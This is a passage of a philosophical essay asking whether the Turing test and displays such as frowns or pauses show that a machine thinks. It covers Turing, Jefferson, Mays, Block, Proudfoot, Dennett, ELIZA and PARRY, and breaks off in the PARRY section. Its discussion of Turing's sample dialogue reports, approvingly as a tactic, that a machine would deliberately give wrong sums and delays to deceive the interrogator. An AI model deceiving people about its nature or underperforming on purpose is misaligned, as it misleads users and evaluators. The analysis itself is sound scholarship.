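# Whether the Turing Test and Expressive Displays Are Adequate Criteria for Machine Thought

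## What it would take for behaviour to show that a machine thinks

Philosophers of mind have long debated whether a machine can think, and much of the debate is about what a machine would have to do before anyone had good reason to say that it thinks. The best-known answer is the Turing test, which grew out of a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In the game, a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. People also associate other outward signs with thought, such as pauses and facial expressions.

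Suppose a cartoon face on a computer's screen furrows its brow while the computer works on a hard problem. One onlooker says the computer is thinking, and another says the face is just a drawing. The furrowed brow is a display, meaning anything an observer can perceive that resembles the outward signs of thinking. The underlying process is whatever happens in the machine between receiving the problem and producing the answer. The onlookers may agree about everything on the screen, but they disagree about what, if anything, the display reveals about the process.

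The remark "it is thinking" can rest on any of three claims, which people often run together:

- Behaviour defines thinking: to think is nothing more than to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways.
- Behaviour is evidence of thinking: observing it makes it more probable that something thinks.
- Displays are cues: people respond to them as signs of thought, whether or not anything thinks.

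The claim about cues is psychological and the easiest to support. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin quoted the anatomist Charles Bell as saying that the knitted brow "conveys the idea of mind". A Hiroshima University press release, *That ‘uhh... lemme think’ face you make?* (2025), describes much the same effect in androids, which people found less creepy when their faces furrowed at the right moment. But this finding is about the people who looked at the androids, and it would hold even if no android had ever had a thought.

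The other two claims are harder to keep apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the move from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour" as "a short and in some ways appealing step". It appeals because people learn words such as "believe" and "want" by watching what others do, and so may conclude that believing and wanting are nothing more than behaviour. The entry also separates a behaviourist attitude from a behaviourist doctrine. Someone with the attitude will not attribute one state of mind to a person rather than another unless the difference would show in behaviour. If I would act the same way whether I believed that it was raining or that the sun was out, nobody has grounds for attributing either belief to me. Most people can accept the attitude. The doctrine goes further, and one can reject it while still treating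 behaviour as the main evidence.

### Criterion and evidence

A criterion of thought is a condition whose satisfaction would settle that something thinks. Evidence only raises the probability. (Usage varies. Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, use "criterion" for good grounds that later facts can overturn, which is closer to what "evidence" means here.)

A condition is necessary for thinking if nothing thinks without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it thinks. For example, being a mammal is necessary for being a dog, and being a poodle is sufficient.

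Passing a conversation test does not seem necessary for thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists intelligent beings that would fail: creatures whose way of life is too unlike ours, creatures that refuse to play games of pretence, and even a machine that thinks lying is wrong and so would admit to being a machine when asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* accordingly treats the test as a way to qualify a machine as intelligent, but not to disqualify it.

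The main dispute is over whether passing the test is sufficient for thought, a claim that has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, passing is logically sufficient, so a machine that passed without thinking would be impossible even in principle. A single coherent counterexample would refute this, however fantastic, and philosophers have offered an imaginary machine that looks up each reply in an enormous table. The weaker version is that, given the laws of nature, nothing that doesn't think would in fact pass. A machine that nobody could ever build does not refute this version. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there may be other ways to fake intelligence even if this one is ruled out.

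A sign can be good evidence without being necessary or sufficient, and medicine is full of such signs. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, work through the case of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects about 1 person in 15,000. On their figures, which they offer as an illustration and do not vouch for, about 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of a group of eye problems, and so do 7% of people without it. The sign is not necessary, since 30% of patients lack it. It is not sufficient either, because plenty of people without the syndrome have bad eyes. But it is ten times as common among those with the disease, and that number, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the sign should move a doctor's opinion. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

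odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of Marfan syndrome are about 1 to 15,000 before the eye examination and about 1 to 1,500 afterwards. The diagnosis remains very unlikely despite the strong evidence because the starting odds were so low. A second sign, an unusual ability to wrap the hand around the opposite wrist, has a ratio of 9 on the same illustrative figures. The two ratios multiply to 90, which brings the probability to about 0.6%. Multiplying them is valid only if the signs are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it.

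The likelihood ratio is the probability of a display if the machine thinks, divided by the probability of the same display if it does not. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the machine thinks, and a frown programmed to appear whenever the processor is busy would have a ratio close to 1. Displays must also be independent to count as separate evidence, so an observer should not count a thoughtful face and thoughtful phrases as two signs if one design team added both to make the machine seem engaged.

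The rule also explains why some conversation tests provide much stronger evidence than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the number of separate sessions among the things that affect the strength of this evidence. An unthinking program might pass one short chat by luck, but enough long sessions make the chance of passing them all by luck arbitrarily small. Repetition guards only against luck, though, so it would not expose an unthinking process that could pass reliably.

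Doctors can estimate the 70% and the 7% because they have other ways of establishing who has the syndrome. But nobody has a set of machines already sorted into thinkers and non-thinkers, which they would need to compare how often each group frowns. So anyone who puts a value on the ratio for a machine is relying, openly or not, on some view of what thinking is.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and psychologism

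Behaviourism here means the view that thinking is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a behaviourist takes "Henry has a toothache" to mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. Even a behaviourist need not conclude that the cartoon face is thinking, since one frown is a tiny part of the behaviour that would make up thinking about a problem.

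The standard objection to behaviourism is that no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry, so the behaviourist can't translate "believes" into descriptions of behaviour without using "wants", another mental word. Hilary Putnam's related objection is that we can imagine perfect actors, some who feel pain and never show it, and others who show every sign of pain and feel none.

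In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block points out that the second kind of actor, who fakes pain without having any, has no obvious counterpart for intelligence. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness. It is hard to see how something could fake intelligence perfectly, on any topic and for as long as one likes, without being intelligent. So even if the usual objections refute the claim that the right behaviour is necessary for thought, they do not refute the claim that it is sufficient. Block thinks the second claim is also false, but that showing this takes a different argument.

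He also objects to any definition of thinking that relies on human judges. If thinking simply is passing the test, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed really thinks, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one because they are easily fooled. It would be strange if whether a machine thinks depended on how gullible its judges were. A judge's verdict can still be evidence if we know something about the judge.

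Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role among inputs, outputs and other states makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. A state of silicon could play that role, just as a state of nerve cells could. A functionalist would ask of the cartoon face whether some state of the computer plays the role that being puzzled plays in a person, and whether that state makes the brow furrow.

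Block uses "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they get from input to output differently. Block denies that this is prejudice in favour of human brains. If we met Martians who conversed, traded and published with us, and then found that their minds worked by quite different mechanisms from ours, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He claims that some processes disqualify a system from being intelligent, which leaves room for many that do not.

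Functionalism and psychologism both direct attention to the inside of the machine, but they can conflict. Some functionalists defend their view by arguing that an inner difference cannot matter to intelligence if it has no effect on actual or possible behaviour, and psychologism denies this. Psychologism is also disputed. A later journal article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's imagined machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

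### The problem of other minds

People credit their neighbours with thoughts without looking inside them, so it might seem unfair to require an inspection of a machine's inner workings. The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know that another being has a mind when only its body and behaviour can be observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out several answers, some of which apply to machines better than others.

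John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings. They have bodies like mine, and they show the outward signs that I know feelings cause in my own case. A talking computer shows the signs but lacks the similar body. Critics have complained that the argument generalises from a single case and that nobody could check its conclusion. Alec Hyslop, who defends it, warns against inferring like causes from like effects, since the same behaviour might have a quite different cause. He prefers to infer like effects from like causes: if physical states of my body cause my mental states, similar physical states in others should cause similar mental states. That version works well for other humans but gives almost no help with a computer, whose physical states are nothing like mine.

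Another answer treats minds as physicists treat electrons, as unobserved things that best explain what we observe. Robert Pargetter sees it as an advantage of this approach that it can apply to other species, whose behaviour and feelings may be unlike ours. For the same reason, it could in principle apply to machines. Whether this approach supports attributing a mind depends on the competing explanations. For other people, the alternatives are far-fetched, such as God working them like puppets, but the frowning computer has an ordinary explanation, which is that somebody drew a face and programmed it to frown.

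John McDowell argues that we can sometimes literally perceive in another person's face that he is in pain, so we do not always have to infer it. To allow for mistakes, he distinguishes behaviour that really expresses a state of mind from behaviour that only appears to, and he grants that an observer may be unable to tell which he is seeing. On this account, the onlookers disagree about whether the cartoon's frown expresses anything at all, and they cannot settle this by looking more closely.

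Any standard for thinking must be one that people can meet too. In *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser starts from two seemingly harmless statements, that his calculator calculates and that calculating is thinking. Together they imply that his calculator thinks, which most people would deny. Requiring autonomy or self-consciousness would exclude the calculator, but he argues that nobody could then verify that anyone else qualifies.

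### Thinking, consciousness and language models

"Thinking" has no agreed definition, partly because we do not understand how people think, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard notes in Science News Explores' *Can computers think?*. It helps to separate thinking from consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinking involves forming concepts, representing things truly and reasoning correctly, and its central feature is that thoughts are about something. Consciousness here means felt qualities, such as what pain feels like. Philosophers disagree about whether either can exist without the other. Those who dismiss a computer's apparent intelligence because it has no feelings seem to assume that thought requires feeling, which needs its own argument. The question here is about thinking, so consciousness comes up only where a source argues about both.

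Language models now make the question pressing. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which each token's list picks up information from earlier tokens, and then calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Engineers first train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it by human writers, repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. They then train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of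 its answers, and problems with checkable solutions, until it converses and solves tasks. Some models also use the same token-by-token procedure to write a reasoning trace before the answer, which companies often show to users as the model's "thinking".

This account leaves open whether the arithmetic in the layers amounts to thinking, and calling it "only prediction" does not describe what the network does to predict well. The account does affect the likelihood ratio. People wrote much of the training text, and they wrote it while puzzled, working things out or changing their minds. Training makes the model likely to produce the phrases that go with those states, so an observer who reads "let me think about this again" has to estimate how often the phrase would appear if the model did not think.

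## Turing's imitation game and what he claimed for it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) first describes the game that grew into the Turing test with three human players, a man, a woman, and an interrogator who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can also type that she is the woman and that the interrogator shouldn't listen to the man, but he can type the same about her, so the plea gives the interrogator almost no evidence.

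Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. If men fooled interrogators in four games out of ten, a machine would meet this standard by fooling them equally often. Turing is inconsistent about who the other player is. At first the machine replaces the man and plays against a woman, but later he has a man take her part. In the three-party test, the version most people now have in mind, a machine and a human being both answer, and the interrogator has to pick the human.

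Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. (A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the computer then working at Manchester.) A machine that only just fulfilled this forecast would still lose 70% of its games, compared with 50% if the interrogators were guessing. If 25 interrogators questioned it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

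Some people later treated fooling 30% of interrogators as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Turing's forecast from his test, since anyone running the test can change the conversation length and the required success rate, and the test might be good even if the forecast was badly wrong. The entry also points out that the interrogator knows one of the players is a machine. It is easier for a program to deceive people who have no reason to be suspicious.

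Turing's claims for the game are harder to state precisely. He offered it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He refused to settle that question by studying how people use the words, since the answer would then depend on something like a Gallup poll. Yet he also described the game as a criterion for thinking, which suggests that its result would be relevant to the original question. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction is about language, and could come true even if no machine ever did well in the game.

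### Why the players are hidden

The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, who type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. Even if engineers could make a perfect imitation of human skin, he saw little point in trying to make a thinking machine more human by "dressing it up ...". He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

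This rule excludes the cartoon face. The interrogator would never see a furrowed brow, so it could not help a machine win, and a machine without a face would be at no disadvantage. Anyone who offers the frown as a sign of thought is therefore relying on something other than Turing's test. Turing's reasons for the rule, though, concern skin and beauty more than expression. Unlike artificial skin, a frown that came and went with the difficulty of the problem would carry some information about what the machine was doing, a possibility he does not discuss. Under his rules, a machine could show difficulty with a problem only through what it typed or how long it took to type it.

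### A pause and a wrong sum

Turing gives a short sample of the questions and answers. The respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. It then solves a simple chess problem after 15 seconds.

The correct sum is 105721. In the hundreds column, 9, 7 and the 1 carried from the tens make 17, so the digit should be 7. The respondent gives 6, the digit a person would get by forgetting the carried 1.

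Turing doesn't comment on the error. He labels the speakers only Q and A, and doesn't say whether A is the machine. He or the printer may have slipped. But later in the paper he considers the suggestion that an interrogator could identify a machine by giving it arithmetic problems and noticing its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and the wrong sum looks very much like one of them.

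If A is a machine, the pause and the error are displays of thinking, but their causes are quite different from those in a person. An electronic computer does not need half a minute to add two five-digit numbers, so the delay would come from an instruction to wait, and the error from an instruction to give a wrong answer. In a person, the delay would come from doing the sum and the error from losing track of it. The interrogator would receive the same answer after the same delay in either case.

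These displays help a machine to pass, because an instant, correct answer would reveal that it is a machine. But they are poor evidence that it thinks. A programmer could add a delay and a forgotten carry to a thinking machine as easily as to a mere adding machine, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The kind of mistake is slightly more informative than the fact that one occurred. People forget to carry, but they rarely produce random digits, and Turing expected that a mechanical fault would probably reveal itself through an unsuitable choice of mistake. Choosing a suitable mistake requires information about how people go wrong, but the interrogator cannot tell whether the machine or its programmer worked that out.

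Turing also considers failures that no programmer could remove. He had proved in the 1930s that any given digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, faces some yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. An interrogator who knew such a question could use it to identify the machine only if the human player could answer it, and Turing points out that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free from such limits.

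### Jefferson's sonnet and the oral examination

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, had already argued against inferring thought from performance. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, he said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write poetry or music "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by a chance arrangement of symbols, and knew that it had written the work. He allowed that a machine might artificially signal pleasure or grief, but called this "an easy contrivance", a description that also fits a cartoon face that frowns on cue.

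Turing replies that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This leads to solipsism, with everyone certain of their own thoughts and nobody else's. Turing grants that this may be the most logical view, but says that people get on with each other by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". On his argument, anyone who extends the convention to people because of how they behave has to explain why a machine that behaves the same way should be left out. This does not prove that other people think, let alone that machines do. One possible explanation for leaving machines out, which Turing does not discuss here, is the bodily likeness between people on which Mill and Hyslop rely.

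His other reply is that Jefferson might change his mind if he could question the machine. Examiners already use the imitation game with one player removed, in the form of the oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagines an examiner questioning a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then suggests that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, brings Christmas to mind, and that he would not object to the comparison even though Christmas is a winter's day. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

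This is a much better test than the sum. Each question depends on the previous answer, and the witness has to draw on metre, the associations of the seasons, and the way a general phrase leaves out exceptions. A machine that only played a recording of a sonnet would fail at once, and Turing thinks Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" referred to such devices. The longer such an exchange continues, the fewer unthinking processes could produce it, and the higher the likelihood ratio. But Turing wrote the witness's lines himself, so they illustrate what good evidence would look like but don't show how many unthinking processes could supply it.

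The idea that open-ended conversation is especially hard to fake is much older than Turing's paper. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and might even cry out when someone touched it in a particular place. He denied that it could arrange words in different ways to answer whatever anyone said in its presence. He also thought that no machine could have enough different organs to act in all the contingencies of life the way reason enables people to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Descartes would have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his conviction that no machine could think, though he expected every machine to fail. The entry also cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes' language test when he wrote his paper.

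Descartes assumed that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. Turing explains that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, if given the right program. The same computer can therefore do different tasks without new parts. This removes one of Descartes' reasons for expecting failure, although it does not show that a program for conversation exists.

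Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, also thought that success in the game would not settle whether a machine thinks. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, denies that Jefferson has to choose between solipsism and the imitation game, because people can be directly aware of their own thoughts and still know other people's indirectly. He also reads Jefferson as making a claim about causes. Thoughts and feelings produce a person's sonnet, but it does not follow that they produced a machine's similar sonnet or its good answers in an oral examination. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it", he writes, which comes close to what Block later called psychologism.

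Mays's best-known example is a man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page. The man gets the right result without exercising any judgement. This works as an objection to relying on a single success, but if he picked the winner every week for a year, people would stop believing it was luck and look for another explanation. Repetition does not weaken another of Mays's examples, a machine built to do intelligence tests. It might solve the puzzles much faster than children do, but Mays thinks nobody would seriously attribute intelligence to it. That machine succeeds reliably, but at only one kind of task. The central disagreement between Mays and Turing is whether a machine could converse well on any subject and still lack intelligence.

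Mays also objects that Turing, after replacing "thinking" with a game, still describes machines as making decisions and deliberately introducing mistakes, without redefining any of those words. The objection is fair in the case of the wrong sum in the specimen dialogue. Calling that mistake deliberate assumes that the machine had an intention, and the dialogue gives no independent reason to think it did.

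### Three readings of the test

Mays took Turing to be a behaviourist, and many people still do. On this reading, the game is a convenient way to check for the right behaviour. The textual support is Turing's decision to replace the question about thinking with one about performance. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) makes this view more attractive with an analogy. Suppose a man speaks perfect Italian for an hour and someone says he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. The remark is silly because fluency consists in speaking like that. Critics of the test think intelligence is more like an infection, in that a patient can have all the symptoms without the germ.

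In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Diane Proudfoot (2020) thinks that the behaviourist reading fails to explain the design of the game. She points out that the result depends directly on what the interrogator decides, and interrogators may be gullible. She also asks why a behaviourist would include deception and a human rival instead of simply giving the machine a series of mental tasks. The rival may serve as a control, since without one a suspicious interrogator could call everybody a machine and a trusting one could call everybody human. Her point about gullibility is harder to answer, because it means that a machine could win without behaving as a person would.

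The philosopher James Moor reads the test as a source of inductive evidence. His reason for believing that other people think is that this belief is part of a theory that explains what they do in terms of inner processes that handle information. He sees no reason why we could not come to know about a computer's thinking in the same way. If a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good inductive grounds for saying that it thinks, though further evidence could overturn the conclusion. Turing's remarks about the oral examination fit this reading well, because an examiner who wants to know whether a student has learnt something parrot-fashion is asking what produces the answers.

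Proudfoot objects that Turing was not trying to find out about inner processes. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing agreed. This supports her objection less than it seems to, because an examiner may mark scripts without watching the candidates work and still treat the scripts as evidence of what they understand. She gets more support from Turing's remark in the same discussion that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. If so, a full account of the inner process would make people less willing to call it thought, and it is hard to see how finding such a process could be the purpose of the test.

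Proudfoot herself argues that Turing treated intelligence much as one theory treats colour. On that theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. She relies mainly on a report Turing wrote in 1948, which contains an early version of the game. In this version, a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out the moves by following written rules. Turing wrote in the report that "our own state of mind and training" do as much as the properties of an object to determine how far we regard it as behaving intelligently. One man might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had discovered its rules, would not.

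From this and other remarks, she derives the condition that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. This excludes imaginary machines that nobody could build and interrogators who are experts on artificial intelligence. She finds the same pattern in Turing's 1951 remarks on originality. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

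This reading explains why the interrogator matters so much, but the 1948 passage can be read more modestly. Turing was writing about what makes people *regard* something as intelligent. That could be an observation about human psychology, which would not imply that a thing is intelligent because people regard it that way. He also did not always treat an observer's surprise as significant. In the 1950 paper, he says that machines often surprise him because he has calculated carelessly. Proudfoot's condition does not make a charming face count as thought, however, because it concerns how the machine appears under the rules of the game, and those rules prevent the interrogator from seeing faces.

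Bernardo Gonçalves, in *The Turing Test Is a Thought Experiment* (2023), questions whether Turing meant anyone to run the game as a practical test. He places it among scientific thought experiments, which people use to examine a concept or challenge an opponent's assumptions, and argues that Turing varied the design to meet particular critics. The 1950 paper offers good support for this reading. When Turing asks why nobody should try the experiment straight away, his short answer is that he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said that Turing intended the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. But Turing described the chess version as an idealised form of an experiment he had done, and it would be odd to include percentages and minutes if he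 had no interest in real trials. He could well have intended the game as both a thought experiment and a practical test.

### Questions as probes

The most persuasive case for the test, which may not be the one Turing intended, treats conversation as a way to learn about something hidden. Hofstadter (1981) gives this argument to Sandy, a philosophy student in the dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*. Physicists cannot see inside an atom, so they fire particles at it and work out its structure from how they scatter. Sandy thinks an interrogator can learn about a mind in a similar way, by asking it questions and studying the answers.

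The analogy with scattering experiments is a good one. In the most famous of them, Ernest Rutherford's colleagues fired particles at gold foil, and a few bounced almost straight back. This was strong evidence for a small, dense nucleus, because an atom with its matter spread out evenly could not have turned the particles round. An interrogator's questions can likewise provide evidence about what is inside a machine, but only if rival accounts of it predict different answers. Asking the sonnet's author about a winter's day meets this condition, because a machine that can work with the associations of words would answer differently from one that plays a recording.

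Chris, the physics student, accepts only part of this. He says the answers let people form hypotheses about inner structures that might explain them, but those structures may or may not exist. He adds that physicists can be more confident because atoms are much simpler than minds and different types of experiment keep confirming their conclusions. Sandy replies that those experiments are indirect too, and that nobody has ever handled an electron. That is true, but it does not answer Chris's point about variety, because a conversation, however long, is only one type of experiment.

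Pat, who studies biology, argues that people do not judge each other by conversation alone, because they also see bodies and watch "faces and expressions". Sandy asks whether Pat would be more willing to believe that a shop mannequin thinks than that a wonderfully programmed computer does. Pat responds with a better reason, which is that a human body matters as a sign that its owner shares one's biological history, so a vague resemblance to the human form is not enough. This reason does not support treating the cartoon face as evidence of thought, since the face has the outward form without the history.

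Daniel Dennett (1981), in *The Mind's I*, defends Turing's choice of task. Beating the world chess champion would have been a poor test, because a machine might do that and nothing else. Conversation draws on so many abilities that, Turing assumed, nothing could win the game without being able to perform "infinitely many other clearly intelligent actions". The game samples a general ability, much as a few well-chosen questions can sample what a student knows about a whole subject. This is the best answer to Mays's machine for intelligence tests, which was good at one thing. But the defence depends on an assumption that Turing did not prove. If engineers found a way to produce good conversation without the other abilities, the sample would no longer be representative.

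Dennett also answers the charge that hiding the candidate in a closed box is unscientific. He says that all science probes closed boxes. Biologists learn about DNA by doing things to it and seeing how it responds. Even cutting something open is another probe, in which a scalpel exposes a surface and light bounces off it into the investigator's eyes. What matters, then, is how directly a probe bears on what one wants to know, and he thinks no probe of intelligence is more telling than the ordinary questions people ask each other. His argument removes the suspicion about judging from outside, but if opening the box is just one more experiment, it also removes any principled reason to keep the box closed.

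Another worry is that a machine might only simulate thought. Dennett observes that a simulated cow gives no real milk, whereas a simulated mathematician that worked well would give real proofs. Cartoonists often draw scientists in front of blackboards covered in formulas that are usually gibberish. These look like a proof to people who cannot read them, but anyone who can read them can check. If thinking is like a proof, a good enough simulation of it is real thinking, and we can tell by examining the product closely. If thinking is more like milk, no amount of conversation will be enough. Dennett raises this question but does not claim that the imitation game answers it.

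The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that a candidate should match what people can do, but he thinks typing is far too small a part of it. People also recognise objects, pick them up and find their way around, so he would test a robot on those abilities too. A machine confined to text might use the word "cup" faultlessly and be unable to pick out a cup on a table. A defender of the original game could reply, with Dennett, that nothing could converse well enough to pass without having most of these abilities or being able to acquire them. Harnad brings back the body that Turing hid, but only to test what it can do, and a thoughtful expression would not help a robot recognise or handle objects.

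## ELIZA, PARRY and the early contests

Turing had to imagine conversations with machines, but from the 1960s onwards people could hold typed conversations with real programs. The early programs make good test cases because we know the rules they followed, and hardly anyone would say that following those rules amounts to thinking. They show what a machine can lead people to believe without thinking, which helps us estimate the harder half of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a display if the machine does not think.

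### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to the computer, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compares the program's method to that of a foreigner with a good ear but very little English. Someone tells him, "I am very unhappy these days." He understands only "I am", but wants to seem sympathetic, so he repeats the other words in a question that works whatever they mean: "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

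ELIZA does the same thing with a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached to each:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and swaps words such as "I" and "you". If it finds several keywords, it uses the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries the keyword's decomposition rules in order. Each is a template that splits a sentence into numbered parts if the sentence fits.
3. It applies a reassembly rule, which builds the reply from stock words and one or more of the parts.
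4. If it finds no keyword, it types a stock remark such as "Please go on", or brings back something from earlier in the conversation.

One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "You are very helpful". ELIZA changes the keyword "you" to "I", giving "I are very helpful". The first template requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't match. The second requires "I are", with any number of words before and after, so it matches and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The reassembly rule is "What makes you think I am" followed by part four, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

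The next time a sentence fits that template, the program uses the next reassembly rule on the list. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says that ELIZA is not very aggressive, and it asks what makes the user think so. When the user later says that ELIZA is afraid, it replies, "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". The program gives this reply, which sounds like a therapist starting to probe, because it comes second on the list.

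The most impressive line comes at the end, where ELIZA appears to connect a new remark to an earlier one. The user types "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". When the user mentioned "my boyfriend" several lines before, the program stored a copy of the remark with a stock phrase in front, to use when an input contained no keyword. "Bullies" contains none, so the program outputs the stored line, and the user or the reader supplies the connection.

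Some of ELIZA's apparent insight comes from Weizenbaum's mind, not from the program. He ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I" because people who say "everybody" are often thinking of someone in particular. The input "I know everybody laughed at me" can therefore produce the shrewd question "Who in particular are you thinking of".

He wrote the best-known script to imitate a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to explore their own statements. A therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users likewise credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight that it had not shown in the conversation.

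Weizenbaum reports that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and calls this a striking form of Turing's test. But he gives no numbers, and he asks what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. Users also wanted to be alone with the program, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. This is weaker evidence that they thought it had a mind, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

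*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, and never set out to invent a chatbot. His paper supports this, since it proposes experiments in which researchers would make the program gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. He concluded that an illusion of understanding is easy to create, and saw a danger in this because people were beginning to rely on computers for important decisions. He thought the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. If a man says that he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener might infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not make such inferences, and it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

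Weizenbaum also remarks that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". This resembles Turing's comment about donkey-work. If every explanation has this effect, the loss of magic is not evidence about whether a program thinks. But ELIZA's explanation also shows that the program would treat "very helpful" and a string of nonsense the same way. Anyone can now check this, because Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they found an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and got the program running again. Researchers were still using ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests in 2025.

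### PARRY

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built at Stanford, has more going on inside. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave it the part of a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker and believes that the Mafia is out to get him. The program keeps three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. If it detects a physical threat in the interviewer's words, fear goes up. If it detects an insult, anger goes up. A rise in either also increases mistrust. The rule for fear and anger is:

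new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

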